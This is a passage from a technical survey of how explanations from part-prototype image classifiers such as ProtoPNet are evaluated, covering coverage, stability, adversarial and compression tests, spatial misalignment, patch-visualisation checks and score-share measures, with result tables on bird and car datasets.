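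The woodpecker model with ten identical head prototypes scores low on both coverage and diversity. Suppose a bird has five parts: head, wing, belly, leg and tail. The model's precision is 1 but its recall is only 1/5, so its coverage is 0.33. Its redundancy is 1 and the Gini coefficient of its counts per part (10, 0, 0, 0 and 0) is 0.8, so its diversity is 0.1. A model with two separate prototypes on each of the five parts would score 1 on both measures. Either model could have a perfect consistency score.

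Lin and Wright tested four models on CUB, all with the same type of backbone. ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes, and DAPL, their own model, ties each of a species' ten prototypes to a different attention component. One version of DAPL also uses CUB's outlines of the birds to discourage activation on the background.

| Model | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.443 | 0.152 |
| ProtoPShare | 0.594 | 0.184 |
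| PixPNet | 0.250 | **0.450** |
| DAPL | 0.589 | 0.277 |
| DAPL trained with outlines | **0.596** | 0.427 |

ProtoPNet's low diversity matches Lin and Wright's findings for individual species. In one example, six of its ten prototypes marked nearly the same wing pattern, and for the American goldfinch, half of them fell on the background. Diversity and coverage need to be read together, since PixPNet has the highest diversity but the lowest coverage. DAPL's coverage is only 0.002 higher than that of the much older ProtoPShare. Its main advantage is in diversity, and most of that comes from the outlines, which the other models did not have.

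The scores also have weaknesses. Lin and Wright do not explain how they obtained the area of each part from CUB's keypoints. They warn that redundancy may depend on the threshold, which they set to 0.2 for birds and 0.5 for a dataset of faces.

A more basic flaw is that the matching rule does not penalize highlighting too much. Suppose all ten of a model's activation maps highlight the whole bird. Each prototype then marks every part, so precision, recall and coverage are all 1. The counts are even, so imbalance is 0, and although redundancy is 1, diversity is 0.5. This model would beat every entry in the table on both scores, even though a user would learn from its explanation only that the photograph contains a bird.

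## Stability: whether small changes to the image move the explanation

Stability measures compare the explanation of a photograph with that of a copy with changes too small to matter to a person. For example, a prototype that marks the head in every photograph of a woodpecker may mark the belly instead when a little noise is added to one of them. A saliency map can shift in the same way.

### Two measures for saliency maps

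Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, compared the change in the map with the change in the image. Let $\phi(x)$ be the saliency map of image $x$, and let $x'$ be any altered copy within a small distance $r$. Their local Lipschitz estimate is the largest ratio between the two changes:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{0<\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\frac{\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert}{\lVert x'-x\rVert}$$

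Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, dropped the division and kept only the largest change in the map, which they called max-sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert$$

Lower values are better for both max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate. Suppose a map assigns attributions of 0.6 to the crown, 0.3 to the wing and 0.1 to the trunk. One altered copy of the image, at a distance of 0.5 from the original, changes the map to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, a shift of 0.14. Another, at a distance of 0.1, changes it to 0.52, 0.36 and 0.1, a shift of 0.10. If no other copy within a distance of 0.5 gives a higher value on either measure, max-sensitivity is 0.14, the shift for the distant copy, and the Lipschitz estimate is 1.0, which is the near copy's shift divided by its distance (0.10/0.1).

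Yeh and colleagues preferred max-sensitivity because the gradients of many networks change abruptly between two almost identical images. The ratio then has no upper limit, whereas max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the attributions do.

Neither value means much by itself, because doubling every attribution doubles both values, even though the heatmap looks the same once the software rescales it for display. Both measures also compare maps pixel by pixel, so they treat a highlight that moves from the crown to the nape the same as one that moves from the crown to the tail, provided the highlighted areas don't overlap.

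### A steady prediction with a shifting map

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added random noise to a handwritten digit and recomputed its explanation maps. The probability of the predicted digit barely changed, but the maps changed noticeably, and those from LIME and occlusion changed greatly. They also searched for the small alteration to a dog photograph that would change its gradient map the most. The altered photograph looked almost the same as the original, and a ResNet classified both as a bull mastiff with nearly identical probabilities (0.7308 and 0.7307), but their gradient maps were very different.

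The search takes so much computation on full-size photographs that they ran it on only a few. The bull mastiff example therefore shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) reports that even minimal white noise, added without any search, visibly changed the explanations from popular methods.

### The stability score for prototypes

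For part-prototype networks, Huang and colleagues measured stability in body parts instead of pixels. They used the same 72-pixel box and the same keypoints as for consistency. For prototype $j$ on photograph $x$, let $o^{\,j}(x)$ be the list of 15 yes-or-no answers that records which parts lie inside the box. With $X_j$ as the test photographs of the prototype's species and $\xi$ as the noise, the score is

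$$S_{\mathrm{sta}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\mathbb{1}\big\{o^{\,j}(x)=o^{\,j}(x+\xi)\big\}$$

If a woodpecker prototype has 30 test photographs and its box contains exactly the same parts before and after the noise in 18 of them, the prototype scores 0.6. The model's score is the average over its $M$ prototypes. Stability doesn't use the kind of sharp threshold that makes consistency hard to interpret.

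The noise is either Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.2, or adversarial, meaning crafted by a search procedure to disturb the prototype's activation map. The effect of a 0.2 standard deviation depends on the scale of the pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, a typical pixel changes by about 51 of 255 brightness levels, which a viewer would see as heavy grain. If the noise is added after the usual normalisation of the image, the change is closer to 11 levels. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the noise was added at the same scale.

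Because all 15 answers must match, the score heavily penalizes small shifts where the bird's keypoints are crowded, yet it can count a prototype as stable when it misses the bird altogether. A box on the head may contain five keypoints, and a small shift that drops only the throat counts as a complete failure, although a user would still see a head. A box on the background contains no keypoints, so if noise moves it from one leaf to another, all 15 answers still match and the prototype counts as stable.

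### Results from 2023 to 2026

The table gives the 2023 stability scores on CUB under Gaussian noise, in per cent.

| Model | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 21.6 | 23.2 | 19.8 | 24.4 | 28.9 |
| ProtoPNet | 53.8 | 56.7 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| ProtoPool | 57.6 | 58.4 | 62.7 | 55.3 | 61.2 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 57.0 | 53.5 | 61.5 | 64.7 | 63.9 |
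| TesNet | 65.4 | 60.0 | 58.2 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Huang and colleagues' model | **72.1** | **70.8** | **63.5** | **67.6** | **71.8** |

Apart from ProtoTree, the models differ much less on stability than on consistency. On ResNet-34, ProtoPNet has less than a quarter of the best model's consistency but three quarters of its stability. Many of ProtoPNet's prototypes evidently mark the same place on a photograph after it changes slightly, but mark different parts on different photographs. The best model's lead in stability is also small on some backbones, at 0.8 points on VGG-19 and 1.5 on DenseNet-121.

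Huang and colleagues report that, among models with the same backbone, more accurate ones generally have more stable prototypes. This pattern can fail when the backbone changes. ProtoPool classified 81.5 per cent of the birds correctly on ResNet-152 and 85.5 per cent on a ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs of wildlife and plants, but its stability fell from 58.4 to 45.8.

In 2026, Carretero and colleagues reported a stability of 75.9 for OPAL under the same Gaussian protocol, above every score in the table. It came second to PIP-Net. The order is quite different from the order on consistency:

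| Model | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | **89.7** |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |
| LucidPPN | **71.2** | 66.3 |
| ProtoPShare | 9.9 | 58.8 |

As with consistency, the comparison mixes new measurements with scores from earlier papers, so the backbones may differ. PIP-Net probably leads because it is trained for something close to what the score measures. Its training takes two altered versions of each image and pushes their feature vectors together. ProtoPShare is the clearest case of stability without consistency. Fewer than one in ten of its prototypes reliably mark the same part across photographs, yet noise leaves the marked parts unchanged more than half the time.

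Comparing OPAL with a version that lacks both prototype competition and the single-location rule is cleaner because the backbone stays the same. Without these two features, stability falls from 75.9 to 65.1, and a developer who checked only accuracy would hardly notice the loss.

### Moving a head prototype to the stomach

Crafted noise can change an explanation far more than random noise can. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when a person would find them similar. They tested each direction of this equivalence separately.

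One experiment added noise to a correctly classified bird photograph in which a prototype matched a sensible place, such as the head. The noise was chosen to lower the prototype's similarity there and raise it somewhere senseless, such as the stomach. It was confined to the relevant patches and changed no pixel by more than 8 of 255 levels. In the reported examples, the network still named the right species, but the box moved to the stomach, sometimes with a higher similarity than the head had originally received.

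The test used 200 correctly classified photographs and the five most active prototypes on each. The attack counted as successful on a photograph if it could make at least one of the five match another location better than its original one. It succeeded on 99.5 per cent of photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0 per cent with ResNet-34. These figures don't imply that an attacker can move any prototype to any location, because one prototype out of five was enough and the new location could be near the old one.

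Hoffmann and colleagues tested adversarial training as a defence, in which the network learns from images that already contain crafted noise. It lowered the success rates to 34.0 and 27.0 per cent. However, accuracy on clean photographs fell from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent and from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent, a loss that few birdwatchers would accept in exchange for prototypes that are harder to move.

### Compression that the explanation leaves out

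The other experiment tested JPEG compression, with no attacker involved. JPEG compression discards fine detail to save space and leaves faint traces that people rarely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues picked half of the 200 species at random and heavily compressed all their photographs, as might happen if a dataset came from two sources, then trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. For test photographs of the compressed species, they recorded the similarity of the most active prototype with and without compression.

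In the examples, the similarity dropped sharply without compression, although the two versions look alike to a person. Different prototypes also scored highest. Accuracy measures how much the network relied on the compression traces. The table also includes the proposed remedy of compressing every training image with a probability of one half, regardless of species.

| Backbone | Half the species compressed in training: same compression in test | Half compressed in training: original test images | Random compression in training: half the species compressed in test | Random compression in training: original test images |
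|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

If accuracy on the uncompressed species stayed at about 80 per cent, the ResNet-18 model's accuracy on the others must have fallen to about 9 per cent once their compression traces disappeared. The model had come to identify those species partly by their compression. Yet the explanation showed one patch of bird next to another and gave no sign that compression mattered. Randomly compressing images during training restored accuracy on the original photographs and made the similarities much less erratic, but not completely stable.

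The two experiments expose different faults. The shift to the stomach came from noise designed to cause it. In the compression experiment, the change in similarity was accurate, because the image no longer contained evidence the network relied on. The fault was that the display could not show what that evidence was.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, reach a related conclusion by changing the prototypes instead of the photograph. They gave ProtoViT, a part-prototype network built on a vision transformer, prototypes taken from photographs of cars, and it still recognised up to 85.7 per cent of the birds in CUB. One explanation matched a bird's eye with a headlight. They conclude that how alike two patches look to people is a poor guide to whether the model treats them as similar. When the prototypes do show birds, visual confirmation bias can hide this problem, because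 people who expect a sensible match tend to find one.

### When a faithful explanation has to change

A method can easily get a high stability score without explaining anything. Yeh and colleagues point out that a method returning the same heatmap for every photograph has a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible value. A prototype that always peaks at the centre of the frame, regardless of what the image shows there, would also get a perfect stability score.

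A harder objection is that an explanation may be sensitive because the model is. Suppose a classifier separates two sparrows by a pale, 25-pixel eye ring. If noise blurs the ring and the classifier relies on the wing bars instead, a faithful map has to move from the eye to the wing, and one that stayed on the eye would be wrong. Something similar may have happened with the bull mastiff. A plain gradient map records how the score would respond to tiny changes in the image. That response can differ between two images that receive the same score, so each map could be accurate for its own image.

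The model therefore limits how stable a method can be. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) derives a bound for SmoothGrad. If $G$ is the largest gradient of the model and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise that SmoothGrad adds to the image before averaging, the map can change by at most

$$\frac{G}{2\sigma}$$

times the change in the image. Doubling the noise halves the bound, and a model with steeper gradients raises it. When SmoothGrad maps are less stable for one classifier than for another, the reason may lie in the classifiers.

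But explanations can become more stable without becoming less faithful. When Yeh and colleagues smoothed gradient maps on ImageNet, max-sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59 and infidelity also fell slightly, from 0.25 to 0.24. Smoothing removed erratic detail that did not help to predict the model's behaviour. The method they designed to minimise infidelity had by far the lowest infidelity in the comparison, 0.04, but also the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33. On handwritten digits the same method did best on both measures, so whether stability and faithfulness conflict depends on the model and the images.

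*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the tension more precisely as one between describing the model at one image and describing its average behaviour around that image. Smoothing helps describe the average but can make the explanation less accurate at the image itself. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had argued that the choice depends on the user's purpose. A developer debugging a classifier needs to see every influence, including background noise that happened to matter in one photograph, and so should accept some instability as information. Someone learning how the species differ needs the features that stay important across slightly altered copies of the photograph, and so has good reason to want an explanation even steadier than the model.

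### Random noise and worst-case noise

Random noise imitates grain from a camera sensor, so a Gaussian stability score estimates how often ordinary variation in image quality would change an explanation. Crafted noise tests whether any disturbance within a given limit could change it. This test is useful if someone may want to mislead the user, or if a developer wants a guarantee of stability.

Random and crafted noise can give very different results. On ResNet-34, Gaussian noise left ProtoPNet's marked parts unchanged in 53.8 per cent of cases, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues could move at least one leading prototype in 93.0 per cent of photographs. These figures come from different measures, so they cannot be subtracted. The crafted noise was also weaker, since its limit of 8 levels per pixel is below the typical change from Gaussian noise on either reading of the scale. The direction of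 a disturbance evidently matters more than its size. Huang and colleagues report that their adversarial scores agree with their random ones, which supports their ranking of the models, but the random score still does not measure the worst case.

Some worst-case measures become average-case measures in practice. Max-sensitivity is the largest change over all nearby images, but Yeh and colleagues estimate it from a random sample of them. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has 150,528 values, so random draws are very unlikely to hit the few directions that move the map most. The Lipschitz estimate uses a proper search, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed it only 200 evaluations per image, and 40 for slow methods such as LIME. Both reported values are lower bounds on the true maximum, so a low value may just reflect a weak search.

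### Recording the prediction as well

The stability score counts every test photograph of the species, whether or not the noise changed the predicted species. Recording the prediction alongside the explanation separates four cases:

| Prediction | Explanation | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Both are stable, or the explanation is constant |
| Same | Different | The explanation is erratic, or the model switched to other evidence |
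| Different | Different | The explanation may be following the model |
| Different | Same | The explanation misses what changed the prediction |

Suppose that two models are tested on 100 photographs each, and that in both models the prototypes mark the same parts after noise is added in 72 of them, a stability of 72 per cent. The first model keeps its prediction every time, so a changed prediction can't account for any of the 28 changes in its explanation. The second keeps its prediction in 75 photographs, and its prototypes mark the same parts in 70 of those and in two of the remaining 25. Its stability is therefore 93 per cent when the prediction is unchanged. The second model's main weakness is the classifier's sensitivity to noise, and making its explanation more stable would hide that weakness.

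The most worrying case is when the prediction changes but the explanation hardly does, which still earns a good stability score. Baniecki and Biecek deliberately produced this case in a PIP-Net trained to diagnose skin lesions. Adding a small mark to the corner of the image changed the diagnosis, while the explanation stayed close to that of the unmarked image. PIP-Net computes its class scores from the prototype scores alone, so some prototype scores must have changed, but a user looking at the highlighted patches could easily miss this.

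*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) includes measures that allow this kind of comparison. It perturbs the whole image and records the change in each prototype's highest similarity, in its rank among the prototypes, and, separately, in the rank of the predicted class. These measures don't need keypoints, so they also work for cars and dogs.

A comparison should include the predicted probability as well as the label, because a classifier can name the same sparrow with a probability of 0.95 before the noise and 0.51 after it. Even an unchanged probability does not prove that the model used the same evidence. In the stomach experiment, the predicted species stayed the same while the similarity at the head fell and the similarity at the stomach rose. ProtoPNet adds those similarities to reach its decision, so the moved box accurately reflected a change in the computation.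 A black-box model's computation can't be inspected this way, but a deletion test on both copies of the image gives some evidence. If removing the eye ring lowers the score in the clean photograph but not in the noisy one, the model has switched evidence and the map should have moved. If removing it has the same effect in both, the map probably moved even though the model's evidence had not changed.

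## Whether a prototype responds to the patch it displays

Nauta and Seifert call the reasoning of a part-prototype network correct by design because the model computes its decision from the same similarity scores that appear in its explanation. The only step they exclude from this claim is the one that turns feature vectors into pictures.

That exemption covers everything the user looks at. The similarity of 6.499 for the woodpecker's head is an exact number in the model's sum, but it describes a feature vector at one of 49 grid locations, while the user sees a rectangle of feathers. The software draws the rectangle after the model has finished its computation, so drawing it somewhere else would not change the prediction.

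### One grid location can depend on the whole photograph

The receptive field of a grid location is the set of pixels that can affect its feature vector. In a convolutional network, each layer combines small neighbourhoods of the layer before it, so the field grows with depth. One layer with a 3 by 3 filter covers 3 by 3 pixels, two cover 5 by 5 and three cover 7 by 7. Deep backbones also shrink the grid, which makes the field grow much faster. According to *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, the receptive field at the feature grid covers the entire image on average for most backbones in earlier work on prototypes. The smallest average, for VGG-19, is about 70 per cent of the image. Vision transformers have the same problem because attention combines information from all patches.

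ProtoPNet's display does not account for this, and treats the top left location of the grid as describing the top left of the photograph. The same paper gives a simple example of how this could be wrong. Suppose that a network swaps the rows and columns of its feature grid just before the comparison with the prototypes. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest similarity, wherever it occurs, so every prototype score and the prediction stay the same. But a match that came from the top right of the photograph now gets a box at the bottom left. Real backbones do not swap rows and columns, and their features usually depend most on nearby pixels, but ProtoPNet's training does not enforce that dependence.

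The size of the box is also arbitrary. The top 5 per cent of a 224 by 224 map is about 2,500 pixels, so the box is at least that large whether the prototype responds to an eye ring or a whole wing. If two distant locations have almost equal similarities, the box has to stretch across both. The smooth heatmap also looks more precise than it is, because the software interpolates its 50,176 pixel values from 49 similarity scores.

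A large receptive field shows only that distant pixels can affect a match. Measuring how much they do requires changing them.

### Changing only the pixels outside the box

Sacha and colleagues call this dependence spatial misalignment. For a prototype *p* and a photograph *x* with feature grid *f(x)*, they define it as the largest change in the activation map that any alteration outside the highlighted region can cause:

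$$\Delta=\max_{\bar x}\ \lVert \mathrm{sim}(p,f(x))-\mathrm{sim}(p,f(\bar x))\rVert$$

Here $\bar x$ stands for any copy of the photograph that differs from it only outside that region. Nobody can try every copy, so the benchmark searches for a damaging one:

1. Find the prototype with the highest activation on a test photograph, and draw its box at the 90th percentile of the activation map.
2. Calculate how each pixel outside the box affects that activation, and change those pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it.
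3. Repeat this 40 times, changing each pixel by at most 0.01 per step and 0.4 in total.
4. Run the model on the altered photograph and compare the results.

Let $b(x)$ be the prototype's box, $g(x)$ its highest activation, and $r(x)$ the number of prototypes from other species with a higher activation. The benchmark averages three changes over the test photographs, which measure the change in location (PLC), activation (PAC) and rank (PRC):

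$$\mathrm{PLC}=1-\mathbb{E}_x\frac{|b(x)\cap b(\bar x)|}{|b(x)\cup b(\bar x)|},\qquad \mathrm{PAC}=\mathbb{E}_x\frac{g(x)-g(\bar x)}{g(x)},\qquad \mathrm{PRC}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[r(\bar x)-r(x)\big]$$

Suppose the box on a woodpecker's head measures 60 by 60 pixels and shifts 10 pixels to the right. The old and new boxes share 3,000 pixels (50 by 60) and together cover 4,200. Their overlap is 3,000/4,200, or 0.71, so this photograph contributes 0.29 to PLC. If the activation falls from 4 to 3, the photograph contributes 0.25 to PAC. If five prototypes of other species now have activations above 3, the photograph contributes 5 to PRC. Lower values are better on all three measures. The benchmark also records the fall in accuracy.

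The table gives the 2024 results on CUB with a ResNet-34 backbone, averaged over three training runs. PLC and PAC are in per cent.

| Model | PLC | PAC | PRC | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| TesNet | **16.0** | **3.4** | **2.9** | 81.6% | 75.8% |

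Changing pixels that ProtoPNet's display presents as irrelevant can thus weaken its strongest match by almost a quarter. ProtoPNet's PAC is only 7.0 with VGG-16, which has a smaller receptive field. This is evidence that the receptive field is a cause. ProtoPNet also has a PAC of 28.4 on Stanford Cars, so the problem is not limited to birds.

### Why the four measures disagree

PAC is the clearest test of whether a match depends on pixels outside the displayed box. If a prototype's similarity depended only on pixels inside the box, no change outside it could lower the prototype's highest activation, because the original match would still be there. Any positive PAC therefore shows that the similarity also depends on pixels the display leaves out.

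The other measures can change even when the match is local. The box contains the top tenth of the activation map, and noise on the tail may legitimately change activations there, which can alter the top tenth. One version of TesNet has a PAC of 0.1 but a PLC of 9.0. Accuracy can also fall when the match is local, because if the box covers the woodpecker's head, the noise covers its wings, and the wing prototypes should respond to that.

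But PAC is a poor way to compare models that calculate similarity differently. Suppose that, in each of three models, the noise raises the squared distance between a feature vector and its prototype from 0.01 to 0.02. ProtoPNet's logarithmic score falls from 4.6 to 3.9, a loss of 15 per cent. ProtoTree uses $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance, and its score falls from 0.990 to 0.980, a loss of 1 per cent. TesNet projects the feature vector onto the prototype. If both have length 1, its score falls from 0.995 to 0.990, a loss of half a per cent.

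TesNet's PAC is seven times lower than ProtoPNet's, and some of that gap probably comes from the scale of the scores. Sacha and colleagues found that TesNet stayed just as robust when they removed its special training objectives, and they suggest that its robustness comes from its similarity function. They would have found the same thing if the function merely made the same disturbance look smaller. TesNet's changes are only about a third smaller than ProtoPNet's on PLC and the fall in accuracy, which depend less on the scale. ProtoTree has the second-lowest PAC but loses the most accuracy.

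### Training a model to ignore what is outside

Sacha and colleagues also tried to reduce the misalignment during training. They ran each photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's highlighted region blacked out, and added an alignment loss that penalises differences between the two activation maps. This lengthened training by about 40 per cent. They combined the loss with masking, which covers one to six random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training images.

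The table gives ProtoPNet's results with each remedy. Accuracy is for the altered photographs.

| Training | CUB: PLC | CUB: PAC | CUB: accuracy | Cars: PLC | Cars: PAC | Cars: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.0 | 23.7 | 68.2% | 35.3 | 28.4 | 78.1% |
| Masking | 16.7 | 5.0 | **77.0%** | 35.2 | 28.3 | 77.8% |
| Alignment loss | 18.3 | 2.9 | 66.5% | 21.8 | 1.7 | 78.5% |
| Both | **8.5** | **1.7** | 74.0% | **12.5** | **1.3** | **86.4%** |

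Using both remedies improved alignment without changing ProtoPNet's accuracy on unaltered photographs of birds, which stayed at 76.5 per cent. The alignment loss alone nearly eliminated the change in activation but did not protect the prediction, on birds or on cars. Masking alone helped a great deal on birds but not at all on cars. A developer who checked only PAC could therefore conclude that the alignment loss was enough, even though the prediction still depended on the background or on other parts of the bird as much as before.

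The same training reduced ProtoPool's PAC much less, from 11.2 to 8.4. ProtoPool's similarity function subtracts a prototype's average activation over the image from its highest activation, so the score depends on the whole image by definition.

### What a worst case can establish

The display implies that the similarity comes from the pixels inside the box. A single change outside the box that lowers the similarity disproves this, so the benchmark can test the display with noise that would never occur in a birdwatcher's photograph.

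The benchmark does not show how often an ordinary background affects a match. An average PAC of 23.7 per cent means that a search can find a harmful pattern, but replacing a branch with a patch of sky might not have a similar effect. The search can also make large changes. Its limit of 0.4 equals 102 of 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about 23 if they are normalised, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues limited their noise to 8. However, 40 steps of 0.01 are only just enough to reach the limit, so a longer search might find a worse pattern.

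To estimate the everyday effect, a researcher could keep the pixels inside the box, replace the rest with parts of other photographs, and record the average change in activation. Pasting in other birds would test whether a head prototype depends on the attached body, and pasting in foliage would test whether it depends on the habitat. Sacha and colleagues chose crafted noise because it lets them control which pixels change and by how much, without making the photograph look very different. That control is useful for comparing models in a laboratory, but a user deciding how far to trust a box also needs to know the everyday effect.

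### Drawing a better picture of the same match

Another response is to keep the model and improve how its patches are visualised. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) compares ProtoPNet's enlarged activation map with two saliency methods, SmoothGrad and prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which adapts LRP to similarity scores. Both methods trace the single highest similarity back to the pixels. The comparison also includes random maps.

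To test the maps, they blacked out up to 2 per cent of the photograph in order of importance, and recorded how much of the original similarity was left. They stopped at 2 per cent to keep the images close to those the network had been trained on. They measured the similarity at its original location instead of taking the new maximum. This avoids a problem that Nauta and Seifert describe, in which a prototype of a car tyre matches another tyre when only one of the four is masked.

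The table gives the average share of the similarity that remained for patches of test photographs, with a ResNet-50 backbone. Lower values are better, as with deletion scores.

| Model and dataset | Enlarged map | SmoothGrad | PRP | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | **0.61** | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | **0.68** | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.95 | 0.82 | **0.65** | 0.98 |
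| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | **0.71** | 0.97 |

ProtoTree's own display is hardly better than a random map. ProtoPNet's does much better on birds, possibly because the researchers cropped those photographs to the bird, which makes it harder to miss the relevant pixels. Results vary a lot between patches, with standard deviations of up to 0.34, but the enlarged map does worse than both saliency methods in every row.

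A poor picture of a patch can make a model look biased when it isn't. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as background if less than 5 per cent of it overlapped the outline of the bird. ProtoTree's model and predictions were the same each time, but 51.9 per cent of its test patches seemed to show background with the enlarged map, compared with 14.5 per cent with SmoothGrad and 0.5 per cent with PRP.

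PRP's figure of 0.5 per cent probably makes the model look better than it is, because a patch that is nine-tenths branch and one-tenth bird counts as showing the bird. The test also favours scattered maps. If a bird fills a quarter of the photograph, about a quarter of randomly scattered pixels will fall on it, so a random map would pass almost every time. PRP's result is credible mainly because it also did best on the deletion test.

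Imprecise boxes can also hide a model's reliance on an irrelevant mark, such as a watermark. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the study, cites earlier work in which this happened with ProtoPNet. The longer version also points out that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses it, and that ProtoPool, ProtoPShare, TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet inherited the same code.

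Nauta and Seifert take the deletion results as confirming that prototype explanations are faithful, since removing the pixels that PRP highlights lowers the similarity faster. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude from the same results that these models are not inherently self-explanatory. Both agree that PRP finds relevant pixels. But PRP is a post-hoc method with its own rules for passing relevance backwards, so its maps need the same testing as a heatmap for a black box. ProtoPNet's advantage over a black box is then that its heatmap explains one similarity instead of a whole class score.

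### How many pixels a match really needs

Xu-Darme and colleagues also used deletion to estimate how much of the photograph affects a match in practice. They extended the deletion to 10 per cent of the image, using PRP maps of the prototypes' own training photographs. ProtoPNet's similarities with ResNet-50 fell by 80 per cent before 2 per cent of the pixels had been deleted. The same fall took about 7 per cent for ProtoTree and for ProtoPNet with VGG-19. They infer that the region effectively determining a match is about this size, far smaller than the theoretical receptive field.

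The inference is too strong, because removing 2 per cent of the pixels may destroy a match even if many of the others also contribute to it. The benchmark of Sacha and colleagues shows directly that pixels outside the box can affect the match.

The comparison between ProtoPNet and ProtoTree again depends on the similarity function. ProtoTree may need more deletion simply because its score is less sensitive. A prototype matches its own training photograph perfectly, and ProtoPNet's score falls very steeply from a perfect match. If the constant $\epsilon$ in its formula is 0.0001, ProtoPNet's score drops by 80 per cent at a squared distance of 0.19, while ProtoTree's drops by that much only at 1.61. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest instead that ProtoTree needs more pixels because it shares prototypes among classes and so focuses less on small details.

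### Limiting the receptive field

PixPNet changes the network by using a backbone whose receptive fields are small enough to cover only part of an object. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* describes a search for such backbones and an algorithm that calculates the exact receptive field of every unit. PixPNet displays the receptive field of the matched location instead of enlarging the activation map, so no pixel outside the displayed patch can affect the similarity.

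This is the only approach here whose design guarantees that a prototype responds to the patch it displays. It does not show which pixels in the patch mattered, so if a patch contains an eye and a piece of branch, the user has to guess which one the prototype responded to. A small receptive field also limits what the model can recognise, as with the BagNet backbones in concept bottleneck models. The loss of accuracy seems modest. *Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) compares published results on CUB and lists PixPNet at 81.8 per cent, the original ProtoPNet at 79.2 and the best prototype models at about 86.

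### How much of the score the display covers

A display can also mislead by leaving out prototypes that affect the score. ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes on CUB, and according to Turbé and colleagues most displays show three or four, which often contribute less than half of the final score. Nauta and Seifert call part-prototype models output-complete by design because the explanation contains everything that determines the class score once the similarities are known, but this is true only of the full list of prototypes.

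Their remedy is to print the share next to the explanation. If $D$ is the set of displayed prototypes, and $w_{k,p}$ and $g_p$ are the weight and activation of prototype *p* for the predicted class *k*, the Score Explained by Composition is

$$\mathrm{SEC}=\frac{\sum_{p\in D}w_{k,p}\,g_p}{\sum_{p}w_{k,p}\,g_p}$$

In the woodpecker example, the head and the wing contribute 10.891 with weights of 1. If the other eight prototypes of the species each had a similarity of 2, they would add 16, and the head and wing would account for only 40 per cent of the total. A user shown only those two strong matches would not know that the eight weaker ones together contributed more.

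Models differ greatly in how many prototypes they use per prediction. On a dataset of computer-generated birds, Turbé and colleagues counted an average of 2 for PIP-Net, 6 for their own model, ProtoFM, 20 for ST-ProtoPNet, a successor of ProtoPNet, and 504 for ProtoViT. Readers are unlikely to check 504 matches, and any four of them may contribute only a small fraction of the score. The count also depends on which prototypes are included. The published figures for ProtoViT on CUB give ten prototypes per prediction, the number belonging to each species, whereas the 504 include every prototype with a non-zero contribution.

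SEC is easiest to interpret when all weights are positive, as they are in ProtoFM. With negative weights, SEC can exceed 100 per cent. For example, if the displayed prototypes add 11 points, others add 3 and the rest subtract 4, the total is 10 and the SEC is 110 per cent.

An explanation can also have a high SEC without showing why the classifier chose one species over another. Suppose a sparrow species scores 20, with 16 points from the displayed head and wing, and its closest lookalike scores 19, with the same 16 points from a similar head and wing. The displayed parts account for 80 per cent of the winning score but none of the one-point margin that decided the prediction.

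### Which activations guarantee the prediction

Abductive latent explanations are designed to cover the whole decision, including the rival classes. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) start by asking which facts about the similarities are enough to logically rule out any other prediction. "Latent" means the facts concern the feature grid instead of the pixels.

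Let *v* be a photograph that the model assigns to class *c*, let $\kappa(x)$ be the predicted class of any image *x*, and let $\mathcal{E}$ be the explanation. It implies a condition $\phi_{\mathcal{E}}$ on the feature grid, which *v* satisfies. The explanation is correct if

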